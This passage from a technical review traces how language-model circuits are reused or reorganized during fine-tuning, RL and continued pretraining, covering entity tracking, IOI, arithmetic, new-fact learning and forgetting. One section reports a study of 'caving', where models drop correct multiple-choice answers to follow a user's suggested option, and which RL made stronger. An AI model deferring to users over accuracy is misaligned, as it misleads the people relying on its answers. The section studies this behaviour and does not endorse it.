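Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. Their comparison of circuits makes this a less pure case of reuse than the conclusion suggests. They also extracted a circuit from Goat itself, which had 175 heads, and 54 of these matched heads in the base circuit. Counting heads instead of edges, the overlap is

$$\frac{54}{72+175-54} = \frac{54}{193} \approx 0.28.$$

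If the 121 other heads began doing this task during fine-tuning, that counts as reorganization by the definition used here, even though the algorithm stayed the same. But the researchers chose how many heads to consider, starting with 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat, so the difference in circuit size partly reflects their choice. When they ran Goat's 175-head circuit inside the unchanged Llama-7B, it solved 77% of the problems, compared with 66% for the 72-head circuit. So at least some of the extra heads could already help before fine-tuning.

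The test would also miss new computation in the MLP layers, because it left all of them in place. It compares finished models, so it cannot show when a change happened, which is why Chhabra and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues followed circuits from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Two hundred examples without a cue

The best-known result on small datasets is from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. They evaluated only its responses. Good responses after so little training make it plausible that the model reused what it had learned in pretraining, but they do not show which components produced those responses.

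Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked at the components after even less training. They studied a bias in how models answer multiple-choice questions. A model that answers correctly may switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". The paper calls such an addition a cue and the switch caving.

Most of the tested base models already followed cues in plain text. In chat format, they rarely dropped a correct answer to follow a cue, but mainly because they rarely answered correctly at all. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. They trained for two epochs with a batch size of 8, or 50 updates, at a learning rate of 0.0002.

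The fine-tuned models were tested in chat format, on questions where the official chat version of the model had chosen the cued wrong answer. Across three samples of 200 training examples, the fine-tuned models chose that answer on 86–94% of the questions. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which other developers had trained from the same base model on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%.

Much of this behavior depended on eight attention heads that Gupta and colleagues had identified in the official chat version. When they reset the outputs of these heads in the 200-example models to their values without the cue, 54–73% of the switched answers went back to the correct one. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 3%. The remaining switches may depend on other components, so the result doesn't rule out some reorganization.

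Two further experiments support the idea that these heads got their role in pretraining:

- **No training at all.** Eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69%. Resetting six heads (three that attended mainly to the letter of the cued option and three that passed on the cue's effect) reversed about half of the switches that the dialogue had caused. Since no parameter changed, the mechanism must already have been there.
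- **Copied weights.** The researchers took the query and output weights of six such heads from the base model and put them into Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Its caving stayed at 81–82%. But when they copied Tulu's first 12 layers into the base model, caving in chat format rose from 21% to 90%.

The copied weights suggest that assistant training reused the heads by changing their inputs but not their role. The result was the same after 939,000 examples as after 200. Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to the circuit they identified, since they copied only some of the weights. The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. When models answered open questions in their own words, resetting its heads reversed 16% of the switches in a small Gemma model and 7% in Llama.

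The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 20, 50, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, keeping the same two epochs and batch size, so the number of updates rose with dataset size, from 5 to 1,250. They report caving and attention from single runs at these sizes, and they used the head-resetting test only on models trained on 200 examples.

### The linear approximation

There is a mathematical reason to expect preservation when the parameters move very little. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained parameters, $\Delta$ the total change from fine-tuning, and $f(x;\theta)$ the model's outputs for input $x$. For a small enough $\Delta$,

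$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\Delta.$$

$J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The largest term the approximation leaves out grows with the square of $\Delta$, so doubling $\Delta$ doubles the linear term but quadruples this error.

If $J(x)$ also stays nearly constant during training, the model is in the kernel regime and behaves as a linear model on fixed features. Suppose plain gradient descent takes one step on a training example $x_t$, and let $\chi_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The parameters change by $-\eta J(x_t)^\top\chi_t$, so the output for any other input $x$ changes by about

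$$-\eta\,J(x)J(x_t)^\top\chi_t = -\eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\chi_t.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are under the pretrained model. Training on one example changes the output for another only to the extent that the two were already similar by this measure. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts how the model uses its existing features but does not build new ones.

How far fine-tuning can move the weights depends on both its duration and the learning rate $\eta$. Adam moves a parameter by roughly $\eta$ or less at each step, so $T$ steps at a constant rate move it by at most about $\eta T$. Fifty steps at a rate of 0.0002 therefore have the same limit as 1,000 steps at 0.00001, about 0.01. The actual distance is usually shorter because successive steps partly cancel.

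Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether real fine-tuning stays in this regime. They trained RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A prompt turned each task into a missing-word problem. For example, a film review was followed by "It was" and a blank for "great" or "terrible".

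A fine-tuning run counted as showing kernel behavior if it met three conditions. A classifier built from the fixed kernel had to reach at least 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy, the linear approximation had to account for at least half of the improvement, and the kernel had to change little during training. Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently. On a film-review task with 64 examples per label, the kernel classifier scored 89.2% and fine-tuning 89.7%. On a task of sorting questions by type, with 16 examples per label, the kernel classifier scored 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%.

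Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to the prompts. For the question-sorting task, the prompt was only a colon, which gave the model little indication of what to do. This explanation is consistent with their theory, which predicts kernel behavior in very wide networks if the pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, can already nearly solve the task. That condition concerns the task rather than the length of training.

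Kernel behavior does not guarantee that a circuit survives. $J(x)$ covers all the parameters, including those of heads outside the circuit, so a small linear change can still give these heads some influence over the answer. The 50% condition also allows a large nonlinear part. Jain and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the kernel view makes the question of feature transfer trivial because it assumes fixed features.

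The approximation should also fail eventually. Malladi and colleagues derived their kernel for the early stage of training with Adam, and they cite Littwin and Yang (2023), who showed that in general no kernel describes Adam when batches are large, for example late in training. Some researchers explain grokking as an exit from the kernel regime. In the caving experiments, adding one fixed vector to an early layer of the base model reproduced the caving of Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which fits the idea that a small change can be enough. But Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the linear approximation held.

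### Short training or suitable tasks

There is more direct evidence that the task matters than that duration does. Malladi and colleagues removed the prompts and put a new classifier on top of the model, without changing the number of examples. On tasks where the kernel had come within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning, the gap grew to as much as 16 points. Jain and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and varied the share of counting problems in pretraining that involved counting "b", from 0.1% to 30%. The model's old ability to count "a" declined most at the low end of that range.

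Learning rate is another alternative explanation. In the compiled models, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning led to either preservation or damage, depending on the learning rate. Malladi and colleagues found a similar case in news classification, where the kernel could solve the task but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behavior. They attribute this to the larger learning rate of the best-performing run.

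The choice of tasks may also have made preservation more likely. Llama-7B already solved 66% of the box problems, compared with 14% for guessing. Its arithmetic training data contained no box problems, and the assistant examples of Gupta and colleagues contained no cues, so neither dataset directly trained the circuit that the researchers later examined. Goat's arithmetic circuits, which its training targeted, could have changed far more than its entity-tracking circuit.

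A better experiment would vary duration and dataset size separately, as far as short runs allow. With batches of 8, 50 updates can cover at most 400 unique examples. A run of 5,000 updates could repeat 200 examples for 200 epochs or use 40,000 examples once. If the circuit survives 50 updates on the 200 examples but changes in both long runs, duration is the likelier cause. If it changes only in the run with 40,000 examples, the number of unique examples matters. The learning rate would have to stay the same throughout, and the experiment would need a task that the base model does well and one that it can barely do.

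## Circuits followed checkpoint by checkpoint through fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can show that a circuit changed, but not when. Several groups have therefore extracted the circuit for one task at multiple checkpoints in a single run. In most of these runs the circuit changed fastest at the start, whereas the hypothesis predicts that it is preserved early and reorganized late. The studies disagree about whether the circuit is reused or reorganized, and much of that disagreement comes from their different tasks and measures.

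### One hundred epochs of indirect object identification

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for 1 to 100 epochs, with batches of 10, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1. One epoch was 636 updates, and 100 epochs were 63,600. They traced the circuit by hand at seven points, much as the original IOI study did.

| Epoch | Updates | Logit difference of the model | Part owed to new components | Circuit's share of the model |
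|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 636 | 6.32 | 1.20 | 1.92% |
| 3 | 1,908 | 11.56 | 2.20 | 1.95% |
| 10 | 6,360 | 15.51 | 1.48 | 1.98% |
| 15 | 9,540 | 16.77 | 0.91 | 2.08% |
| 25 | 15,900 | 19.47 | 0.37 | 2.25% |
| 50 | 31,800 | 22.87 | 0.35 | 2.41% |
| 100 | 63,600 | 26.83 | 0.41 | 2.68% |

Before fine-tuning, the logit difference was 3.55. To measure how much new components contributed, the researchers ran only the original circuit's components inside the fine-tuned model and compared the resulting logit difference with that of the newly traced circuit. New components contributed about 19% of the new circuit's logit difference at epoch 3 but only 1.5% at epoch 100. After 63,600 updates, the heads that did the task in the pretrained model still did nearly all of it.

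These heads had become much stronger. One of the original name movers, for example, attended less to the repeated name and wrote the remaining name more strongly into the residual stream. Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification, which is a form of reuse. They also found some reorganization, as a few new heads began copying what existing heads were doing. One backup name mover became a regular name mover within three epochs, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. They found no new algorithm at any checkpoint.

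The circuit grew by 40% between epochs 1 and 100, even though the contribution of the new components shrank after epoch 3. This may be partly because GPT-2 small also has negative name movers, heads that lower the logit of the correct name. These heads grew stronger throughout training. The contribution of the new components is a net difference, so the effects of helpful and opposing components could partly cancel.

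The logit difference rose by 2.8 in the first epoch and by only 0.08 per epoch over the last fifty, but it never levelled off. It grew by 9.2 from epoch 1 to epoch 10 and by 11.3 over the next tenfold increase in training. This steady growth on a logarithmic scale looks like a model becoming more confident in answers it already gets right.

Even this run was too short to test whether weight decay eventually dismantles a pretrained circuit. At these settings, decay alone would need more than ten times as many updates to halve a weight.

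In another run, Chhabra and colleagues mixed the IOI sentences with about 213,000 children's stories and trained for one epoch, or more than 21,000 updates. The logit difference reached 13.51, but the circuit made up only 1.92% of the model, the same as after one epoch on IOI alone. In the IOI-only experiment, the circuit reached 2.25% after 15,900 updates. The circuit's growth may depend more on repeated passes over the IOI sentences than on the number of updates, but one run of each kind is weak evidence.

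### Corrupted data and relearning

The same researchers also trained the model on corrupted sentences without changing the dataset size, batch size or learning rate. In one dataset, every sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, or 3,180 updates, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it instead of the other name. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect.

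This is reorganization because the model switched to a different algorithm, although most of the change took place inside the original circuit's heads. Training on clean data for 20 times as many updates produced no such switch, so for IOI the content of the training data mattered more than the length of training.

Another dataset ended each sentence with a random name that had not appeared before. After three epochs the model barely distinguished between names. In one example, the correct "Mary" had a logit of 21.70, and "Elizabeth", which was not in the sentence, had 21.40. The S-inhibition heads had begun to suppress both names in the sentence, and the name movers had stopped copying. A third dataset, which replaced the second mention of the giver with a new name, caused no significant change in the mechanism.

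Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on clean IOI sentences, for three epochs after the random-name data and five after the repeated-name data. Both models recovered circuits close to the original, with a few extra components and faithfulness of 95% and 96%. This does not show that the old mechanism survived the corruption, because retraining lasted as long as the corruption had and the models could have relearned the task. The experiment also lacked a control model that had never learned IOI, whereas Jain and colleagues had an equivalent control for their counting task.

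The pattern also held for a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning roughly doubled the output of one important head, from 17.31 to 36.72, and left its role unchanged. Three epochs on sentences whose end year came before the start year removed most attention heads from the circuit and made MLP layers favor earlier years. Three more epochs on correct sentences restored the heads to the circuit.

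### Arithmetic that the model cannot yet do

GPT-2 small is already about 98% accurate on IOI, so fine-tuning can improve it only slightly. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies found so little reorganization. They chose arithmetic tasks, including addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences and least common multiples. Pythia-1.4B initially got between 10% and 47% of the answers right on these tasks, and full fine-tuning raised its accuracy to between 64% and 100%.

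The researchers trained on 80% of each task's 2,000 to 5,000 examples for two to four epochs. With an effective batch size of 32, this came to only 100 to 500 updates. They extracted circuits with EAP-IG before training and at ten checkpoints.

Edges joined and left the circuit faster than nodes did, partly because of how the measure works. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that the key components mostly stay intact while their connections change in strength and pattern. These changes in connections count as reorganization under the definition used here.

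The number of changes fell from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy improved. Noise in the extraction is unlikely to explain this, because using the same procedure at every checkpoint should produce about as much noise late in the run as early on. Many training programs lower the learning rate over a run, which could explain some of the decline, but these runs began with 50 warm-up steps, during which the rate was rising.

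The same pattern appeared with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and in two other open models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest change rates.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the edge changes could guide training, by giving LoRA a higher rank in the five layers whose edges had changed most. On sums with numbers up to 300, accuracy reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the extra rank went to five random layers. On number sequences, accuracy was 92.2% with the selected layers and 81.7% with random ones. The edge changes therefore marked layers where training could use extra capacity, which would be surprising if the changes were only an artifact of the cutoff.

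EAP-IG finds the edges behind a model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved only 10% of the sums with numbers up to 500, so its faithful circuit mostly produced wrong answers. Replacing that circuit is weaker evidence of reorganization than replacing one that worked.

### Two hundred observations per run

Chen and colleagues took the most frequent measurements, extracting circuits 20 times per epoch as they fine-tuned all parameters of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for ten epochs. In each run, they trained the model on a target task, such as arithmetic or choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, while trying to preserve its behavior on school science questions. The circuits' components were individual weight matrices.

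Circuit distance from the starting model grew on every task, and was generally larger for attention components than for MLP components. Attention circuits were also less stable across data samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention-based skills migrate easily, while knowledge stored in MLP layers mostly stays in place. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the attention distance in their rescaled units was 1.54 to 1.65 for two tasks that depend on attention (continuing repeated patterns and reversing lists) and 1.15 to 1.20 for two factual tasks.

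There are two reasons to be cautious about the contrast between attention and MLP layers. First, circuit distance sums over edges, and these models have many more attention components than MLP components. Unless the rescaling corrects for this, attention could score higher even if each edge changed equally. Second, in the pronoun task, the final distance was slightly larger for MLP components (0.95) than for attention (0.89).

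Circuits also changed on tasks the model had already mastered, though less. In Mistral-7B, the final attention distance was 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks with an initial accuracy below 40%, and 0.89 to 1.12 for tasks above 70%. When the researchers trained only on 500 examples per task that the model already answered correctly, the distance was still 0.80 to 1.06. Some of this change may only be strengthening, since training can keep reinforcing an answer that is already correct.

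The experiment most relevant to the hypothesis varied the number of IOI sentences used to fine-tune Mistral-7B. A program generates these sentences, so larger datasets contained the same kind of text.

| Training examples | Accuracy gain (points) | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.5 | 1.57 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 31.4 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
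| 5,000 | 32.0 | 1.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 32.6 | 1.52 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 36.1 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With 200 times as many examples, the attention distance fell by 5% and the circuits became more stable. If every run lasted the usual ten epochs, the number of updates also grew 200-fold, so the result counts against both dataset size and duration as triggers for larger changes. It also counts against the idea that small datasets protect pretrained circuits, because 500 examples were enough to produce the full distance. But the table shows only final distances, which do not distinguish greater strength from new connections.

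Chen and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained circuit can be used to choose which parameters to train. They updated only the 800 most important components of the arithmetic circuit in Mistral-7B and froze the others. This worked no better than updating 800 random components. Updating the components of a circuit extracted after ordinary fine-tuning worked better, which suggests that the two circuits differed in ways that mattered for learning.

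In a follow-up, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit before the main run. They first train for one epoch on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which moves the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. If $E(a)$ is the effect of component $a$ on the task and $S$ is the gradient of that effect with respect to the parameters, they estimate the effect after full training as

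$$E_{\text{after}}(a) \approx E_{\text{before}}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

$K$ scales the small step up to the length of a full run, and the researchers average over ten values of $K$. In their experiments, this method guided fine-tuning better than circuits taken from the unmodified model. The formula assumes that the effects change fairly smoothly along one direction, so its success is some evidence that the first steps already indicate how a circuit will change. However, a method can choose useful parameters without accurately predicting the final circuit.

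### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own sampled answers and makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on science questions, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The study looked only at attention heads and measured retention, the share of the base circuit's heads that also appear in the later circuit.

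The circuit retained 63.5% of its original heads after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and 59.0% after two, so most of the loss occurred in the first epoch. Under RL, retention was 69.8% after one epoch and 72.5% after two. The RL run started from a supervised fine-tuned model, so the comparison is between stopping after supervised training and continuing with RL. The higher retention may mean that RL brought base heads back into the circuit.

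These retention figures are less impressive when compared with chance. The base circuit contained 51.6% of the model's heads. In a separate comparison of the final circuits, the circuit after supervised fine-tuning contained 46.0% of the heads. A random set of that size would include about 46% of the base circuit, and the actual figure was about 52%. For RL, chance was about 51% and actual retention was 68%. Either supervised fine-tuning reorganized the circuit almost completely or the extraction method does not pick the same heads reliably. Repeated extractions from the unchanged model would distinguish these explanations, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report any.

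In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) extracted circuits every 100 steps while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to reason through mathematics problems. Under supervised fine-tuning, many heads joined the circuit and most stayed. About half of the new heads had appeared by step 100. Setting around ten of them to zero brought benchmark scores close to zero, so the model had come to depend on them. Under RL, heads joined and left as the reward rose and fell, and few new heads remained at the end.

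Park and colleagues found these circuits by contrasting text in a reasoning model's style ("Okay, so I have this problem") with text in the base model's style. Some of the new heads may therefore contribute more to the new writing style than to the mathematics.

Gupta and colleagues found that RL kept the cue-following heads described earlier but made the cue more influential. They compared checkpoints before and after the final RL stage of two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, and the cue's effect grew in 12 of 13 tests. They then gave each checkpoint the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the first of these heads. For cues such as "I think the answer is B", this moved the effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. RL therefore reused the same heads and largely changed the inputs they received.

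*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activations after RL in several other model families. An increase in activation strength alone would also count as reuse of the pretrained circuits.

### Amplification and rewiring can both be true

The length of training does not explain why Chhabra and colleagues found mainly amplification while Wang, Hu and colleagues found extensive rewiring. Adam can move a parameter by roughly the learning rate times the number of updates at most, which is about 0.64 for 100 epochs of IOI and no more than 0.004 for the full fine-tuning runs on arithmetic. The connections in the arithmetic circuits changed even though this limit was about 160 times smaller.

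Initial accuracy is a better explanation. The IOI circuit already worked, so strengthening it was enough to lower the loss, whereas Pythia-1.4B had no comparably successful arithmetic circuit to strengthen. Chen and colleagues found that circuits changed more on tasks the model had not mastered, which is consistent with this explanation.

The studies also measured change differently. Chhabra and colleagues grouped heads by role, while Wang, Hu and colleagues counted edges that crossed a cutoff. A head can keep its role while many of its weaker connections change, so edges can cross the cutoff without any head changing roles. On IOI, Chhabra and colleagues found the same heads doing the same job in GPT-2 small, while Chen and colleagues found a large circuit distance in Mistral-7B. Because the measures differ, a circuit that only became stronger could produce both findings, though the models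 differ too.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports a similar split within one model. In four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, the raw activations stayed very close to the base model's, with a cosine similarity above 0.96 (1 means the same direction). But sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a small number of features, showed clear drift. A study of this model could therefore find either preservation or change, depending on its measure.

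The most useful missing experiment is to run the pretrained arithmetic circuit inside the fine-tuned model, as Chhabra and colleagues did for IOI. If the circuit's original edges still produced most of the correct answers, the rewiring would be largely superficial. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model would depend on connections outside that circuit.

### Candidates for a late jump

Most of these runs contain no late jump, but a few results could be signs of one.

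Chhabra and colleagues report a "phase shift" in self-repair, the tendency of other heads to compensate for a removed one. For one name mover, self-repair increased linearly with training and then stopped following that trend. They describe this as an initial investigation, and their main measurements show no matching jump in how the intact model performs IOI.

When Park and colleagues trained a small Llama model with RL, many more heads became active after step 500. This did not happen when they trained Qwen the same way. Park and colleagues suggest that the changes from RL spread more widely in Llama because it was weaker at mathematics, but they present this as a correlation.

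Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe a "breaking point" for supervised fine-tuning. When accuracy on the new task was below 50%, supervised fine-tuning retained about as much of the base circuit as RL did, but when accuracy was above 65%, it retained much less than RL. This would be a threshold in task performance, not in duration or dataset size. Three broad accuracy bands in one model cannot show whether the change is sudden.

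The most interesting candidate is a run in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B only on continuing repeated patterns.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Distance from the starting circuit | Circuit stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
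| 7 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 1.34 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.35 | 0.89 |

Measured by distance, nearly all the change happened in the first epoch. Accuracy collapsed at the same time but recovered only from epoch 5 onwards, while stability rose from 0.25 at epoch 4 to 0.89 at epoch 10. The effects of individual edges must have kept changing after the distance levelled off, because results from different samples of the task became more consistent.

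A circuit's distance from the original does not always reveal this kind of change. Two circuits can each be 1.4 away from the original and up to 2.8 away from each other, so the model could have reorganized its circuit a second time between epochs 4 and 8 without moving further from where it began. Measuring the distance between successive checkpoints would show whether it did. Stability rose over several epochs, so any second reorganization was probably gradual.

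## Long continued training: early rewiring and slow drift

A model's outputs often adapt to new training data early in a long run, so any late reorganization should appear in the training that follows. In continued pretraining on new facts, circuits changed fastest at the start, and training for 100 epochs on a small dataset brought no late improvement. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, a gradual change did appear long after the outputs had settled, but it eroded old abilities without building new ones.

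### Ten epochs on revised Wikipedia pages

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied continued pretraining on facts that had changed. For each of 100 people and places, they collected the main Wikipedia page and the 99 other pages that mentioned it most, which came to 9,171 documents after removing duplicates. OLMo-7B, an open language model, had seen older versions of these pages in pretraining, and the researchers continued training it on the January 2025 versions. The style was therefore familiar to the model, and the differences were mainly in the facts.

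The researchers trained OLMo-7B and two Llama models for ten epochs. All runs used LoRA on only the query and value matrices of the attention heads, so the MLP layers stayed frozen. After each epoch, they asked the model ten questions about every person or place and measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer.

Mousavi and colleagues extracted circuits only from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. They report that training replaced most of the original circuit's edges in the first epoch, and overlap with that circuit kept falling afterwards. Replacing edges counts as reorganization, and it happened at the stage when early preservation predicts reuse.

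The later changes in the circuit had little effect on average recall, which rose from 30% before training to 40% at epoch 4 and was still 40% at epochs 6, 8 and 10. But the questions the model answered correctly changed. At each of these checkpoints, five or six people or places had fallen below 60% recall after being above it one epoch earlier. Accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell, from 50% to 26% over the ten epochs.

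Mousavi and colleagues then ran the original circuit's edges inside the later checkpoints and counted how often the right answer was among the top ten predictions. The original edges performed best in the last epochs, so training had not moved the whole task to other edges. They conclude that training repeatedly rewrites the pathways for factual recall, but this result also fits the possibility that the model reused part of the original circuit and that many of the replaced edges contributed little.

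All the circuit measurements used one sentence, "The name of the current head of state of … is", with the blank filled by each of 16 countries. Three of the people listed as answers (Donald Trump, Karol Nawrocki and Catherine Connolly) took office after the researchers downloaded the training pages, so the training text could not have described them as the current heads of state.

Circuits for a single sentence template may also be weak evidence about factual recall in general. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task and finds average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. In one case, a circuit from one variant had 39% faithfulness on another variant, whose own circuit had 93%. Mousavi and colleagues repeated their extraction five times on the same template and countries, and the results barely varied. This suggests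 that random extraction noise did not cause the drop in overlap, but it doesn't show that other facts would give the same result.

### One hundred epochs without a late recovery

Mousavi and colleagues also tested whether the model needed more training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages, again with LoRA. With two samples per batch, this took at least 5,000 updates, and probably far more because they split long pages into several samples.

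Recall peaked at 37–38% at epochs 3 to 5, then fell to 20–23% and stayed there, below the model's 30% before this training. Accuracy on the unrelated questions fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs and never recovered. Neither decline was visible in the training loss, which dropped quickly and levelled off.

Recall did not rise again after the loss settled, as it would have if this model had eventually generalized in the way that grokking experiments describe. This counts against the idea that repeating a small dataset for long enough reliably triggers a useful reorganization. Recall might still rise later in training, and full fine-tuning might give a different result. The researchers extracted no circuits from this run, so they can't tell whether recall fell because the circuit changed or because other parts of the model interfered with it.

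### New facts and their circuits

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, report that circuit overlap rose throughout continued pretraining, whereas Mousavi and colleagues saw it fall. Both trends can describe the same process, because Mousavi and colleagues compared each circuit with the first one, while Ou and colleagues compared each with the last. A circuit that moves steadily away from its starting point also moves towards its end point.

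Ou and colleagues trained four models on invented biographical facts about 50,000 people. A fifth of the people were real celebrities with false details, and the rest were fictional. To see whether a few edges came to dominate the circuit, the researchers calculated its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e),$$

where $P(e)$ is the share of the circuit's total importance that belongs to edge $e$. Lower entropy means that fewer edges carry most of the importance. In every model, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the turning point a phase shift from forming the circuit to optimizing it.

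The turning point came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium, and epoch 1 in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which have over a billion parameters each. Much of this difference comes from counting in epochs, because the models used different batch sizes and sequence lengths. If the training program filled every sequence, the turning points came after about 2,100, 2,400, 1,200 and 2,400 batches, respectively. The turning point is a threshold in the sense used here, because the rate of change differs before and after it. But rapid rewiring slows down at this point, whereas the hypothesis predicts a point where rewiring begins.

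The new connections mattered for performance. Ou and colleagues took the sets of edges found at different checkpoints in GPT-2 small and tested each set throughout training. By the end, the sets found after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those found before it.

The components changed too. In the GPT-2 models, heads that read from the person's name and extract a fact about that person were almost absent from the circuit at first and became more common until the turning point. Heads that read mainly from words such as "lives in the city of" became less common. The circuit did reorganize, but as with arithmetic, the original circuit could not yet give the right answers.

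In another run, Ou and colleagues trained the final GPT-2 small model on a new set of people for ten epochs. They report that more than 60% of the circuits' edges changed. Replacing exactly 60% of the edges in a circuit of fixed size gives an overlap of 0.25. Two random circuits of the size used here, 8,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, would overlap by about 0.14. The old circuit was still partly recognizable. When the researchers mixed some of the old biographies back into training, parts of the old circuit became active again and the model forgot less.

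Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, found similar timing when they trained models on facts about real concepts with fictional names. They tracked properties of each concept's circuit, such as the density of its connections. These properties rose sharply during the first 1.5 epochs and stabilized after about epoch 5. When the researchers then trained the models on biographies, the properties rose briefly, declined and stabilized again. A circuit can exchange many edges without becoming denser or sparser, so a stable density does not mean that the edges stayed the same.

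### A grammar with deleted rules

A change that starts only after the outputs have adapted is easier to study when researchers know exactly what the model has to represent. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Random Hierarchy Model, which is an artificial grammar for generating text, not a neural network.

The main version has 24 symbols and four levels of rules. One symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on until there are 16 visible tokens. At every level, each symbol has six possible pairs. For example, K might become BD, QA or one of four other pairs. The pairs are chosen at random and then fixed, and within a level no pair belongs to two symbols, so a reader who sees QA can infer K. The grammar allows $24 \times 6^{15}$ sequences, or about 11 trillion.

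Luo and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 12.6 million parameters, on next-token prediction for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs that each symbol could become at every level of the grammar. For instance, K could still become BD but no longer QA. They continued training on sequences from this reduced grammar for up to 10 million steps. Every batch contained 128 freshly generated sequences, so the number of unique examples grew with the number of updates.

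The researchers measured two kinds of forgetting separately:

- **Generation.** They let the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The rate was about one half before fine-tuning.
- **Representation.** They took a sequence $x$ from the reduced grammar and replaced one permitted pair with a deleted pair for the same symbol, giving $Rx$. They then compared the model's final internal representations of the two sequences:

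$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\big].$$

Here $\hat h$ is a standardized vector with $d$ entries. A value near 1 means the model still treats BD and QA as two ways of writing K. For comparison, the researchers replaced K with a different symbol and measured how far the value fell.

The model soon stopped generating deleted rules, first at the lowest level and last at the top. Throughout this period $q^R$ stayed close to 1. It started to fall towards the value for a different symbol only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time for all the levels tested.

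The delay also appeared in the model's abilities. Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it continue. After the early suppression, it usually wrote a second half that used permitted rules and fitted the first. Much later, when the first half contained deleted rules, it began to write second halves that did not fit. It almost never did this otherwise, so it had lost the ability to read the deleted rules as well as the tendency to write them.

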